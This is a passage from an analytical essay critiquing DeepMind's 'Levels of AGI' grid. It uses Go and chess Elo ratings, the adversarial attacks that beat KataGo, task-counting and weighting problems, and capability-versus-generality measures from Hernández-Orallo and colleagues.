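Elo ratings show that caution doesn't explain AlphaGo's grade. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, which is 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for a lead of 400. Morris and colleagues cite two papers for AlphaGo, and the 2017 one describes AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave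 and colleagues, 2022) gives figures, compiled from earlier publications, that put AlphaGo Zero about 760 points above the AlphaGo that had played Lee, though the programs' thinking times differed. Level 4 therefore includes two versions of AlphaGo about 760 points apart, while AlphaZero is in Level 5 with a lead of only about 70 points over the stronger one.

Oddly, the Level 4 programs have more direct evidence of superiority over people than Stockfish or AlphaZero, because they played champions in public. Stockfish built its reputation against other chess engines. AlphaZero's standing relative to people also rests largely on indirect comparisons, since it beat AlphaGo Zero, which was stronger than AlphaGo, which beat Lee. Wang and colleagues tried to rate a replica of AlphaZero that had never played a person. When the replica examined 800 positions per move, a small budget for such a program,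 its rating came out between 3,174 and 3,813, depending on which weaker program or player they used as the reference point. The top human stood at 3,845, so that range runs from about 300th in the world to nearly first. With 16,000 positions per move, the replica gained about 1,040 points, enough to pass the top player even from the lowest estimate. The same network could well be an Exceptional system at 800 positions per move and looks Superhuman at 16,000.

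The most likely explanation for the split is that Level 5 went to programs so strong that nobody still disputes their superiority, and Level 4 to programs that won a famous match. This distinction is reasonable, but it isn't in the definition.

### KataGo and the worst case

A chain of comparisons works only if strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. In 2022 Wang and colleagues found an exception while studying KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learns by playing itself, much as AlphaZero did. When it examined 512 positions per move, they estimated its rating at about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human's.

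The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond, but couldn't see the network's internal workings. It had no special powers in the games themselves. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. More search helps, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

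The adversary loses to amateurs, but its trick is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games. Without computer help, the expert then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Others have used the trick against several other leading programs.

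KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. New attackers often beat the programs using each of the three defences.

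| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table use some version of the ring. Human players find the versions similar and about equally easy to stop, but a program that has learned to handle one often fails against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness: one attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of the program, at 512 positions per move, by getting it to give away two stones for nothing. The defences did reliably stop attacks that the program had already met. After the nine rounds, one new attacker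 won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096.

On average, KataGo is far better than people who play ordinary Go, but in the worst case it loses to a player who knows its weakness, even one many professionals would beat. Taken literally, the claim that it "outperforms 100% of humans" is false, because at least one human beats it nine times out of ten. The weakness also extends to AlphaZero, one of the grid's examples. Wang and colleagues describe another team's attack that beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of Go games at 800 positions per move, though the replica may not have been superhuman at that setting. Neither study attacked a chess program, and Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

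KataGo still plays Go better than the program that beat it with one trick, and better than the amateurs who can beat that program. But a user who has to rely on a system may care more about its worst blunder than about its average performance. Tseng and colleagues offer a usable standard for this: nobody should be able to make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. None of the defended programs met it. A Level 5 grade would be much clearer with a note on whether it refers only to average play or the system also meets a standard like this one.

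### Why a calculator is at Level 0

No living person can match a pocket calculator at multiplying ten-digit numbers. The calculator therefore meets the definition of a Level 5 superhuman narrow system, and has for decades. But Morris and colleagues place calculator software at Level 0, "No AI", together with compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions.

"Levels of AGI" puts calculator software at Level 0, "No AI". Poor performance can't be the reason, so the rating must depend first on whether a system counts as AI at all. The paper doesn't say how it decides this, and its other examples rule out the obvious tests. Learning from data can't be required, because simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU are at Level 1 and Deep Blue, whose engineers tuned it by hand, is at Level 4. Doing something people find hard can't be enough either, since calculators do long multiplication,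 which is very hard for people.

The test that seems to fit best is whether the program follows a known procedure that guarantees the right answer. Arithmetic has such a procedure, but understanding English instructions and predicting protein structures don't. For chess and Go, the only guaranteed method would take impossibly long. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers, proving that neither side can force a win and finding a strategy that never loses. Oddly, under this test, a checkers program that became unbeatable by adopting their solution would fall from Level 5 to Level 0.

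Any test of this kind also depends on how a system gets its answers, even though the grid's principle is to judge capabilities, not processes. Mechanical Turk, the other Level 0 entry, is also classified by process, since it is there because people do the work. The principle seems to apply only to systems that have already passed some test of what counts as AI.

SAE's driving levels don't have this problem, because no automation is the lowest amount of automation, whereas "No AI" isn't the lowest amount of performance. It would be cleaner to grade the performance of everything and ask separately whether it is AI. The calculator would then be a superhuman system that isn't AI, and people would see that superhuman performance at one narrow task is neither new nor rare. AlphaFold 2 is impressive because scientists had worked on its problem for 50 years without solving it, but the grid has no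 axis for the difficulty of a task.

### Differences above the best human

The levels below Level 5 divide up the range of human skill. Level 5 covers everything above the best human, so a program that barely beats the champion gets the same rating as one that never loses to anyone. This is a serious gap for specialists, because many of them do their most useful work above the best human level.

Elo ratings can measure how far a game program is ahead of the best humans, since programs can keep playing each other after people are no longer useful opponents. Wang and colleagues rated KataGo at about 2,738 with no search, the strength of a weak professional, and at 3,063 with eight simulated continuations per move, within the world's top 500. With 512 continuations it reached 4,500, and the top human, at 3,845, would expect to score about 2% against it. The grid would grade that version Superhuman,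 along with any stronger one, but their Elo ratings would differ. For an earlier KataGo network, Wang and colleagues extrapolated a gain of about 834 points from a fiftyfold increase in search, or nearly 150 points per doubling. A game program's grade therefore means little without its search budget.

An Elo rating reduces all of a player's results to one number, which is used to predict the result against any opponent. The prediction is usually right, but it fails for the adversary. The adversary scored 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, which implies a rating about 620 points higher. KataGo's rating at that setting was at least 4,500, so the adversary's would be above 5,100, far higher than any human's in history, yet amateurs beat it. The further a rating is above the last human opponent, the more it depends on results against programs that may share the same blind spots.

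Elo also requires contests with winners and losers, which most specialist work doesn't have. Protein predictions are scored with GDT_TS, which doesn't depend on how competitors perform. But errors in the laboratory structures make a perfect 100 very unlikely, and AlphaFold 2 is already close to the practical limit on many targets. A successor that was twice as accurate might score hardly any higher. Scientists would need better experiments to rank predictors beyond that point.

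## Generality: two columns or several grades

The grid's Narrow and General columns aren't opposites, because Narrow depends on how clearly a system's tasks are defined and General depends on how much the system can do. A Narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a General one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. If a company put a thousand specialist programs behind one menu, for chess, tax returns, translation and so on, the package would be Narrow by the letter of the definition, because its list of tasks is clear, though few people would call it that. It wouldn't be General either, because it couldn't learn a task that isn't on the menu.

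Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant are a real example. Morris and colleagues put them in the Narrow column with Deep Blue. But in a report for the European Commission, *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies*, Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) describe such assistants as covering many domains. They answer spoken questions, play media, control household devices, and manage email and calendars. This range is much wider than chess but still much narrower than a person's. Models that cover a whole scientific field are also somewhere between narrow and general.

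Morris and colleagues left open which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must master and whether some are compulsory. A share makes sense only if people agree on how to count tasks, and tasks are harder to count than the people in a reference sample.

### One task or three

AlphaZero shows the difficulty. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied one learning algorithm to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The algorithm knows only the rules, starts from random play, and improves by playing against itself. In 100-game matches, it won 28 games and lost none against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90 and lost eight against Elmo, a champion shogi program. The researchers used the same network design and nearly the same settings for all three games, but trained a separate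 copy for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

"AlphaZero" can mean the algorithm, which has mastered three games and could perhaps learn more, or a single trained network, which has mastered one. Someone who installs all three networks as a package has a program that plays three games, and can't tell from its play whether it contains one network or three.

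The number of tasks a system can do also depends on what counts as a task. If "playing board games" is a single task, AlphaZero's three games count as one. Silver and colleagues also had it play Stockfish from each of the 12 most popular human chess openings, so one could count 12 tasks within chess alone. Similarly, DALL-E 2 could be credited with one task, turning descriptions into pictures, or with dozens, such as making portraits, landscapes, logos and diagrams.

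Suppose a system is Competent at six of the ten tasks on a list, or 60%. If one of those six is split into five smaller tasks and the system is Competent at all five, it passes ten of 14, or 71%. If one of the four it failed is split into five instead, and it fails them all, it passes six of 14, or 43%. If "most" means more than half, the system's overall Competent grade therefore depends on how the list's author divides the tasks.

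The share of tasks a system passes depends on how the tasks are divided, even when the system itself doesn't change. If a system passes p of n tasks, splitting one passed task into k parts raises its share to (p + k − 1)/(n + k − 1), which approaches 100% as k grows. Splitting one failed task into k parts lowers the share to p/(n + k − 1), which approaches zero. Merging tasks reverses the effect.

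Splitting a task into smaller ones can add information. Dividing "make a picture" into scenes, hands and lettering would have exposed the failures that kept DALL-E 2 out of the Exceptional row. Splits are a problem when they only repeat a result, as when portraits of men and portraits of women are counted as separate tasks.

One could try to rule these out by counting two activities as separate tasks only if skill at one doesn't carry over to the other. Chess and Go would then be two tasks for AlphaZero. But *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) shows that skill can carry over to varying degrees. The researchers trained networks on one game with an AlphaZero-like method, then tried them on another game or a variant of the first. Some played well immediately, especially when moved from a smaller game to a larger one. Others benefited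 from their earlier training only after further practice, and in some cases it did harm even then.

How much skill carries over from one task to another also depends on the learner. A person who knows chess presumably has a head start at shogi, but AlphaZero's shogi network began from scratch. Tasks that are separate for a program might therefore be duplicates for a person, yet the grid has to use the same list for both.

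### Weighting tasks by value, work or difficulty

Weighting the tasks can prevent the splitting trick. Breadth is then the share of the total weight that belongs to tasks the system passes. If image generation has a weight of 10 and someone divides it into five parts, the weights of the parts still add up to 10, so the total doesn't change. The weights can be any quantity that adds up, such as money or hours.

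Economic value is an obvious measure to consider, since OpenAI's definition of AGI already relies on it. Morris and colleagues agree that it could be used, but they have two objections. First, some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. They concede that these abilities may count indirectly, through the sale of books and films or the success of a chief executive. Second, a system produces economic value only when people use it, and laws or social attitudes may keep people from using a capable system. Morris and colleagues would rather choose tasks that people value in a broad sense, including socially and artistically.

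Automation also changes prices. Once a machine does a task cheaply, people pay little for that task and its weight falls. A system could then seem to become narrower because it had succeeded at the tasks it automated.

One could weight each task by the hours people spend on it at work, using official labour statistics, which an AI developer can't easily pad. This would suit a forecast of which jobs AI might affect, but it would be a poor measure of breadth, because a chatbot that only handled customer complaints could outrank a system that covered every branch of mathematics. It would also leave out unpaid activities and give almost no weight to work that few people do, such as predicting protein structures.

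Weighting tasks by difficulty is worse. A heavy weight for protein structure prediction would make AlphaFold 2, one of the grid's clearest specialists, look broad, and breadth would become a second measure of performance. The difficulty of a task also isn't the sum of the difficulties of its parts. Writing a long program is hard, but most of its individual lines are easy, so splitting the task would again change the total.

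It also isn't clear whether difficulty should be measured for people or for AI systems. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at chess is good evidence of general intelligence in a person, because people have to use general abilities to learn the game. But a program may play just as well because its designers built it for chess.

Value and hours measure how much tasks matter, and difficulty measures how hard they are, but breadth depends on how much they differ. A suitable weight would give a tenth board game less credit than a first translation task. It would require a measure of how similar two tasks are, and the transfer experiments suggest that similarity partly depends on the system.

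### Six grades of generality

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel call the DeepMind grid a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. They argue that forecasting an AI agent's impact requires knowing how general it is, not just whether it is narrow or general. For example, a specialist may do serious harm within its own field but is unlikely to cause problems across many sectors. They propose six grades and rate four systems.

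| Grade | What the system can do | Systems rated |
|---|---|---|
| G.0: Null value | Has no application, or can't perform a task in any domain | None |
| G.1: Single speciality | Masters one specific task, such as one game, but can't transfer its abilities even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2: Task domain mastery | Masters a closely related set of tasks with a common structure and type of objective, such as playing board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
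| G.3: Multiple task domain mastery | Operates successfully in domains that require different cognitive abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4: Majority task domain mastery | Operates successfully in most domains of human cognitive tasks | None |
| G.5: Fully general AI system | Does the entire range of human cognitive tasks in all domains | None |

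Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo at G.1 because it plays only Go. They rate Waymo's car at G.2 because it handles the range of tasks involved in driving and navigation. ChatGPT-3.5 is at G.3 for tasks such as finding information, giving advice and translating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also at G.3, for its language use, analytical abilities and operation of a computer. Both are old models, and their ratings don't apply to their successors.

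The extra grades separate systems at both the narrow and general ends. AlphaGo and a self-driving car are both Narrow in the DeepMind grid, though the car has a much more varied job. The grid's General column contains ChatGPT and would also contain a system that could do everything people can, whereas the extra grades would put them at G.3 and G.5 respectively. G.3 is still broad, because it includes chatbots without tools, models that can also operate a computer, and any other system that can handle several dissimilar domains but not most of them.

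G.4 again requires counting, because nobody can identify most domains without a list of them. The problem is smaller than before, since splitting chess into 12 openings doesn't change the number of domains, but someone still has to decide whether law and accounting are one domain or two. The lower grades also require "mastery" while G.3 requires only successful operation, so the scale measures some performance as well as breadth.

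Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not rate AlphaZero. Its chess network alone seems to be G.1, for the same reason as AlphaGo. All three networks together fit G.2, which has playing board games as its example. The algorithm fits G.2 only if it gets credit for games it has to learn from scratch. The grade depends on what counts as one agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent, but they do not settle the question.

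It seems best to grade what a user receives, before any further training. The package of three networks would then be G.2, and a single network G.1. *AlphaViT* (2024) describes agents whose networks train on several board games at the same time. Such an agent would be G.2 under any interpretation, if it plays the games well enough to count as mastering them.

Whether chess, shogi and Go are "closely related" is also debatable. In all three, two players take turns and can see the whole board, but Silver and colleagues stress how much the games differ for a neural network. The rules of Go are the same all over the board, while a chess pawn's options depend on its position, and shogi players can return captured pieces to the board. Even so, G.3 would be too high, because it requires different kinds of cognitive ability and not just different rules.

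The ban on transfer in G.1 causes another problem. Some networks in the 2021 transfer experiments could play a larger version of their game without more training. Read strictly, G.1 excludes these networks, but one game on two board sizes is hardly a task domain. The simplest fix would be to drop the ban and define G.1 as mastery of one task, even if a little of that skill transfers.

### Scales for one technology at a time

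Martínez-Plumed and colleagues grade generality separately for each technology. Their charts, which build on the earlier paper *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels*, plot generality against readiness, measured on a nine-level NASA scale that runs from the observation of basic principles to a system proven in real operation. A robot vacuum cleaner that roams the floor has reached level 9. A robot that also picks up objects, puts them back and cleans vertical surfaces with people and pets around would rate much lower.

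The charts don't need a count of tasks, because each level of generality has to include everything in the level below it. A system that can do everything another can, and more, is broader on any list of tasks and with any positive weights. In this sense, AlphaZero's three networks together are broader than its Go network alone. But neither AlphaZero nor DALL-E 2 can do what the other does, so comparing their breadth requires a count, a set of weights or a judgement.

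The disadvantage is that the levels mean something different for each technology, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that no standard scale exists. For image and audio generation they use three:

- At Level 1, systems make static content close to what they trained on, for instance by sharpening a photograph or ageing a face.
- At Level 2, they keep more complex or moving content consistent, for instance by matching lip movements to speech.
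- At Level 3, they create content outside their training domain, such as artwork that combines unrelated concepts.

They cite the original DALL-E as an example of progress at Level 3, the most general level, while Morris and colleagues class its successor, DALL-E 2, as Narrow. Both placements are reasonable because DALL-E was general for an image generator but only generated images.

The levels can also mix several properties. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues usually combine the range of situations a technology can handle with its robustness to poor conditions, such as noise. For machine translation they reuse an older scale in which some steps reflect autonomy or quality, and they admit that these don't necessarily match generality. They also note that dividing one level into two or three can make a steep drop in readiness look gradual. So the length of a step on the chart means little, although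 its direction is clear. The readiness ratings date from 2022 or earlier and are now mostly of historical interest.

*RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), a method that uses language models to rate the readiness of AI projects, replaces the generality axis with a rule that each project is judged at the scope its description claims. If the evidence covers less than that, the project gets the rating that the evidence supports for the broad claim, which is generally lower. If the description limits its own scope, the project gets a rating within those limits.

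Under this rule, the DeepMind grid's entry "AlphaZero: Superhuman Narrow AI" would become "superhuman at chess, shogi and Go". A claim that AlphaZero is a superhuman *game player* would have to hold for poker too. For a specialist, stating the scope is more useful than the word "narrow" and adds only a few words, though it doesn't rank systems by breadth.

### Why learning new skills matters

A general system does more things than a narrow one, but it must also be able to learn new skills, which makes the difference one of kind as well as number. Morris and colleagues consider this ability essential because nobody can optimise a system in advance for every possible use.

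Chollet's stronger argument is that adding tasks to a fixed test doesn't make it a different kind of test, because developers know the tasks and can prepare the system for each one. The thousand-program menu could pass a test of a thousand known tasks and fail at the next one. To find out whether a system can learn, testers need tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

Chollet's scale grades systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position doesn't generalise at all. *Local* generalisation means handling new cases of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs the system hasn't seen. *Broad* generalisation includes situations the designers could not foresee within a wide category of tasks, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. *Extreme* generalisation extends to entirely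 new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet's only examples of this were humans and possibly other intelligent species. Each of AlphaZero's networks would be local on this scale, since it handles new positions, but only in one game.

However, learning comes in degrees too. AlphaZero's algorithm learned a new skill when it overtook Elmo at shogi after less than two hours of training. But it needed exact rules, a separate network, and more than 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate and learn from its practice games. Chollet argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough data or built-in knowledge, so a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. The DeepMind grid sets no limit on practice or human help, so "can learn new skills" might describe almost any machine-learning method.

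Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality, which is hard to reconcile with leaving open whether any task is compulsory. Language models can learn a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, and they easily meet the requirement if that is enough. If the learning has to last and grow with experience, Todd's judgement that the models of early 2026 were worse at this than almost all people would count against even an Emerging grade for that ability. If lasting learning were compulsory, ChatGPT would have to leave the General column, but it is much too broad for the Narrow one.

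This is a good reason to record learning separately from range. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, treats learning and adaptation as a separate dimension but has none for generality. With both dimensions, one could describe AlphaZero's algorithm as a narrow system that learns and the thousand-program menu as a wide one that doesn't. The two columns of the DeepMind grid can't express either combination.

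The requirement is still worth keeping for any system that claims to be general. Listing more tasks or splitting them more finely can raise the share a system can do without giving it the ability to do something nobody prepared it for, which is much of what people want from a general system. To test for this ability, evaluators would have to use unfamiliar tasks, fix the amount of practice and help, and check whether the system still has the skill later.

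## Whether the two axes are independent

A grid with two axes suggests that a system can move along one without moving along the other. Whether performance and generality are independent depends on what "independent" means. The height and weight of adults, for example, have independent definitions, because each can be measured without the other. Nearly every combination is also possible, since some people are tall and light and others short and heavy. But height and weight aren't statistically independent, because taller people tend to weigh more.

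The definitions of performance and generality are not independent, because the definition of generality already includes a level of performance. Still, almost every combination of the two is possible. Whether they rise and fall together in real systems has to be measured, and a grid of twelve cells is too coarse for that.

### A performance threshold inside the definition of generality

Morris and colleagues define a system's generality relative to a target level of performance, so one must choose the target before applying the definition. The chatbots of 2023 covered a very wide range of tasks at the level of an unskilled person but a small range at the level of a skilled adult, and both ranges describe their generality.

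*OS-MAP* (2025), a test of AI agents that operate computers, also sorts its tasks into a grid, with five levels of automation and three scopes of generalisation. It describes these dimensions as orthogonal, meaning independent. This is fair for the tasks, because a task can have any combination of the two labels. But an agent's generality is again the range of tasks on which it meets the performance threshold.

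The dependence between the axes is easiest to see on a curve. Let the breadth B(L) be the share of tasks on which a system reaches Level L or higher, which is the same as F(L) in the grading rule. Every task that a system does at Level 4 also counts towards Level 3, so B(L) can only fall or stay flat as L rises. The system's row in the grid depends on the cutoff someone chooses on this curve.

Suppose a system does four of ten tasks at Level 5 and the other six at Level 1. Then B is 100% at Level 1 and 40% at every level from 2 to 5. The system is at Level 5 if it has to reach a level on at least 40% of the tasks, but at Level 1 if it has to do so on at least half. No cutoff puts it in between. The same jump can happen when the cutoff requires most of the tasks. A system that does nine tasks at Level 5 and one at Level 1 drops from Level 5 to Level 1 when the cutoff rises from 90% to 95%,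 the range where Morris and colleagues seem to expect the real cutoff to lie.

Which of two systems is broader can also depend on the performance level required. If breadth means the number of tasks done at Level 3 or better, a steadier system that does all ten tasks at Level 3 is broader than the uneven one with four strong tasks, by ten to four. If the threshold is Level 4, the uneven system is broader, by four to zero.

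The grading rule also makes some combinations of grade and breadth impossible. If q is again the share of tasks that counts as "most", a system's grade is at least L exactly when B(L) is at least q. Suppose we measure breadth as B(3), the share of tasks done at Level 3 or better. A system's grade is then at least 3 exactly when its breadth is at least q. On a chart of grade against breadth, two of the four corners must therefore be empty whatever the test results, the one for grades of 3 or more with breadth below q and the one for grades below 3 with breadth of q or more.

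At the top of the scale, performance affects breadth in another way. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superhuman general system might have skills that people lack, such as communicating with animals, and so might cover a broader range of tasks than systems at lower levels. The list of tasks would then depend on how good the system is.

### The width of a specialist's task

By this reasoning, "Superhuman Narrow AI" should be an empty corner of the grid, since AlphaFold can do almost nothing on a general list of tasks. The cell is filled because narrow systems are rated on a shorter list, which for AlphaFold contains only one task. Like the language models of 2023, the uneven system could appear in the table twice, as an Emerging AGI on all ten tasks and as a Superhuman Narrow AI on its best four.

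A specialist's row then depends on how someone words its task. AlphaFold 2 is at Level 5 if the task is to predict the shapes of single proteins. If the task is to predict the shapes of biological molecules, it also covers complexes of several proteins, where people could still improve on automatic predictions in 2024, and RNA and DNA, which AlphaFold 2 doesn't handle. The same program would get a lower grade for this wider task, perhaps much lower.

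A wider description doesn't always hurt, because adding tasks that a system does well raises the share it passes, just as splitting them does.

Aguilera Briones objects to definitions of AGI that rest on performance alone, because whoever claims to have achieved AGI chooses the tasks and can enlarge or narrow the set after seeing the results. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more mathematical version of this objection, arguing that there is no standard distribution of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of resources on which to compare systems. It also argues that people aren't general by any formal standard either, since they adapted to a narrow range of tasks and fail at some that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic.

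One way to handle this is to publish a curve of a system's performance against generality instead of assigning the system to a single cell. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues do roughly this in their charts of readiness against generality, where the line for home-cleaning robots falls as generality increases.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also suggest that a steep drop may mean the more general versions need new fundamental research, while a flat line at middling readiness may mean the obstacles have more to do with safety, usability or what society expects of the technology. They allow that individual cases may need a different interpretation. A single cell records only one point on the line, so it can't show the slope.

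### Two numbers from the same curve

The best reply to the threshold argument is that two coordinates can share an input and still carry different information. Body mass index, for example, is weight divided by the square of height, so it depends on height by definition, but two people of the same height can have very different indices.

Two systems can have the same performance level but different breadths. Suppose a system is an Expert if it does most tasks at Level 3 or better, where "most" means at least half, and its breadth is the share of tasks it does at that level. A system that does six of ten tasks at Level 3 and can't do the other four is then an Expert, and so is a system that does all ten at Level 3. Their breadths are 60% and 100%, a difference that would matter to anyone choosing between them.

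So the dependence in the definition doesn't make the second axis useless, but this reply works only for a grid that states its cutoffs. The Levels of AGI grid leaves them open, so two careful people can put the same system in different cells based on the same scores without breaking a rule. The grid also has only two columns for breadth, which discards most of the extra information the second axis was supposed to add, and both systems in the example might well land in the same column.

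### Whether a system could occupy every cell

The four cells for general systems are empty because Morris and colleagues knew of no system that fit them when they drew up the table. Such systems are still logically possible. A system's level on one task doesn't logically determine its level on another, so one can write down a set of scores that fits any cell.

Some of the empty cells describe performance that is physically possible, not just logically possible. Probably no single person matches the median skilled adult at most tasks, because the comparison group for each task consists of people who have that skill, and nobody has most skills. But a large organisation could. If it employed a median practitioner of every task on the list, it would be Competent across the whole range, and with practitioners from the 90th or 99th percentile it would be Expert or Exceptional. Its staff could also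 learn new skills. Whether a single AI system can achieve such broad performance at those levels remains open.

Some tasks have a ceiling that people already reach. A careful adult never has to lose at noughts and crosses, so no system can outperform every human at it, except perhaps by playing faster. Including enough of these tasks in the list would make artificial superintelligence, the cell for general systems at Level 5, impossible to reach. If "most" meant 95% of tasks, for example, and more than one task in 20 had such a ceiling, no system could qualify.

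A better-known obstacle comes from the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, which imply that no system can excel at all possible problems if every problem counts equally. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) explain in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* that the assumption of equal weight fails when very hard problems are less likely than easy ones, as they are in games and tests designed for players with limited resources. A list of human cognitive tasks is a tiny and very unusual sample of all possible problems, so the theorems don't prevent one system from doing well on it.

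Limited resources could still make some combinations of performance and generality rare, though not impossible. Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, suggest that the more a system specialises, the less computing power it may have left for other kinds of task. They describe capability and generality as heavily decoupled but "not entirely orthogonal".

People also tend to forget that a system can have wide range and low skill, perhaps because brilliant specialists are more memorable than mediocre generalists. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) ask whether one can conceive of a general system that isn't very intelligent, such as an assistant that can do many things, but only simple ones. They describe the language models of that time, which came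 close to this, as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks.

### Capability and generality on a scale of difficulty

To find out whether two quantities are correlated, one needs a number for each, and the formula for one must not build in the other. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues get both numbers by grading the problems instead of the performance. They give an agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program, problems of known difficulty and plot its success rate at each difficulty. The result is the *agent characteristic curve*. Write h for difficulty and ψ(h) for the agent's average success, from 0 to 1, on problems of that difficulty. The definitions are then:

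- Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve, ∫ψ(h)dh.
- M is the same area with every success weighted by its difficulty, ∫h·ψ(h)dh.
- Spread is √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality is 1 divided by the spread.

Capability, Ψ, is measured in the same units as difficulty. It is the difficulty the agent would reach if all its successes were on the easiest problems. An agent whose successes do follow this pattern has a curve that stays at 1 up to difficulty Ψ and then drops to 0. Its M is Ψ²/2, the smallest value possible for that capability, so its spread is zero. The spread grows when the agent solves harder problems while failing some easier ones.

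Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, who used an earlier formula for the same idea, illustrate it with calculators. An ordinary pocket calculator is general at multiplication even though it fails on numbers with too many digits, but one that could multiply only even numbers would not be general. Suppose difficulty is the number of digits. One calculator multiplies everything up to difficulty 5. Another goes up to difficulty 10 but works only if the first number is even, so it solves half the problems in that range. The table adds a third machine that multiplies long numbers but not short ones.

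| Agent | Capability | M | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Solves half of everything up to difficulty 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Solves everything from 5 to 10 and nothing easier | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

For the calculator that works half the time, 2M is 50 and the square of its capability is 25. The difference is 25, so the spread, which is its square root, is 5. All three machines have the same capability, so capability alone doesn't distinguish them.

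The last column gives a version of generality that runs from −1 to +1, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use to compare tests with different scales. An agent scores +1 if it solves every problem up to some difficulty and none above it, 0 if its success doesn't depend on difficulty, and −1 if it solves only the hardest problems. The score also depends on the test's maximum difficulty. If these tests ran to difficulty 20, the calculator that works half the time would score above 0, because it would fail more often on hard problems than on easy ones.

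Even scores across tasks don't reliably show that an agent is general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example of two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. The first agent's scores vary little (a variance of 0.016) and the second's vary a lot (0.203), so the first looks more general. But it fails on problems at every level of difficulty, including all the problems in one of four subject areas. The second handles the easy problems well and fails on the hard ones, as one would expect of a generalist with limited ability. Judging generality by evenness would also make a system that fails at everything count as general, because its scores are perfectly even.

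On this measure, capability and generality can vary almost freely. The three machines have the same capability but differ in generality. An agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and one that is perfect up to difficulty 2 are both completely general, but the first also solves harder problems. Capability determines generality only at the ends of the scale. For example, an agent that solves every problem in the test must be completely general.

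The formula also shows why the correlation could be positive or negative in practice. A small increase in success at difficulty h changes the square of the spread by 2(h − Ψ) times that increase. An agent that starts solving more problems becomes more capable, but it also becomes more general if those problems are easier than its current capability, and less general if they are harder. Fixing a system's basic mistakes therefore pushes the correlation up, while improving its results on the hardest problems pushes it down.

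The choice of formula can decide the result in advance. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) takes up the idea of measuring generality by spread and makes a good case for it, since two systems can have the same average score when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. But it prints a different formula for spread, based on how far an agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty. This formula gives a perfect agent a spread of 3.2 if its limit is difficulty 5 and 9.1 if its limit is 10, so the agent seems to lose generality merely by becoming more capable. An agent that solves half of everything up to 10 gets 6.5, which makes it more general than one that solves all of it, and that can't be right. Correlations between capability and generality calculated this way would lean towards the negative whatever the data.

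### Correlations in people, animals and programs

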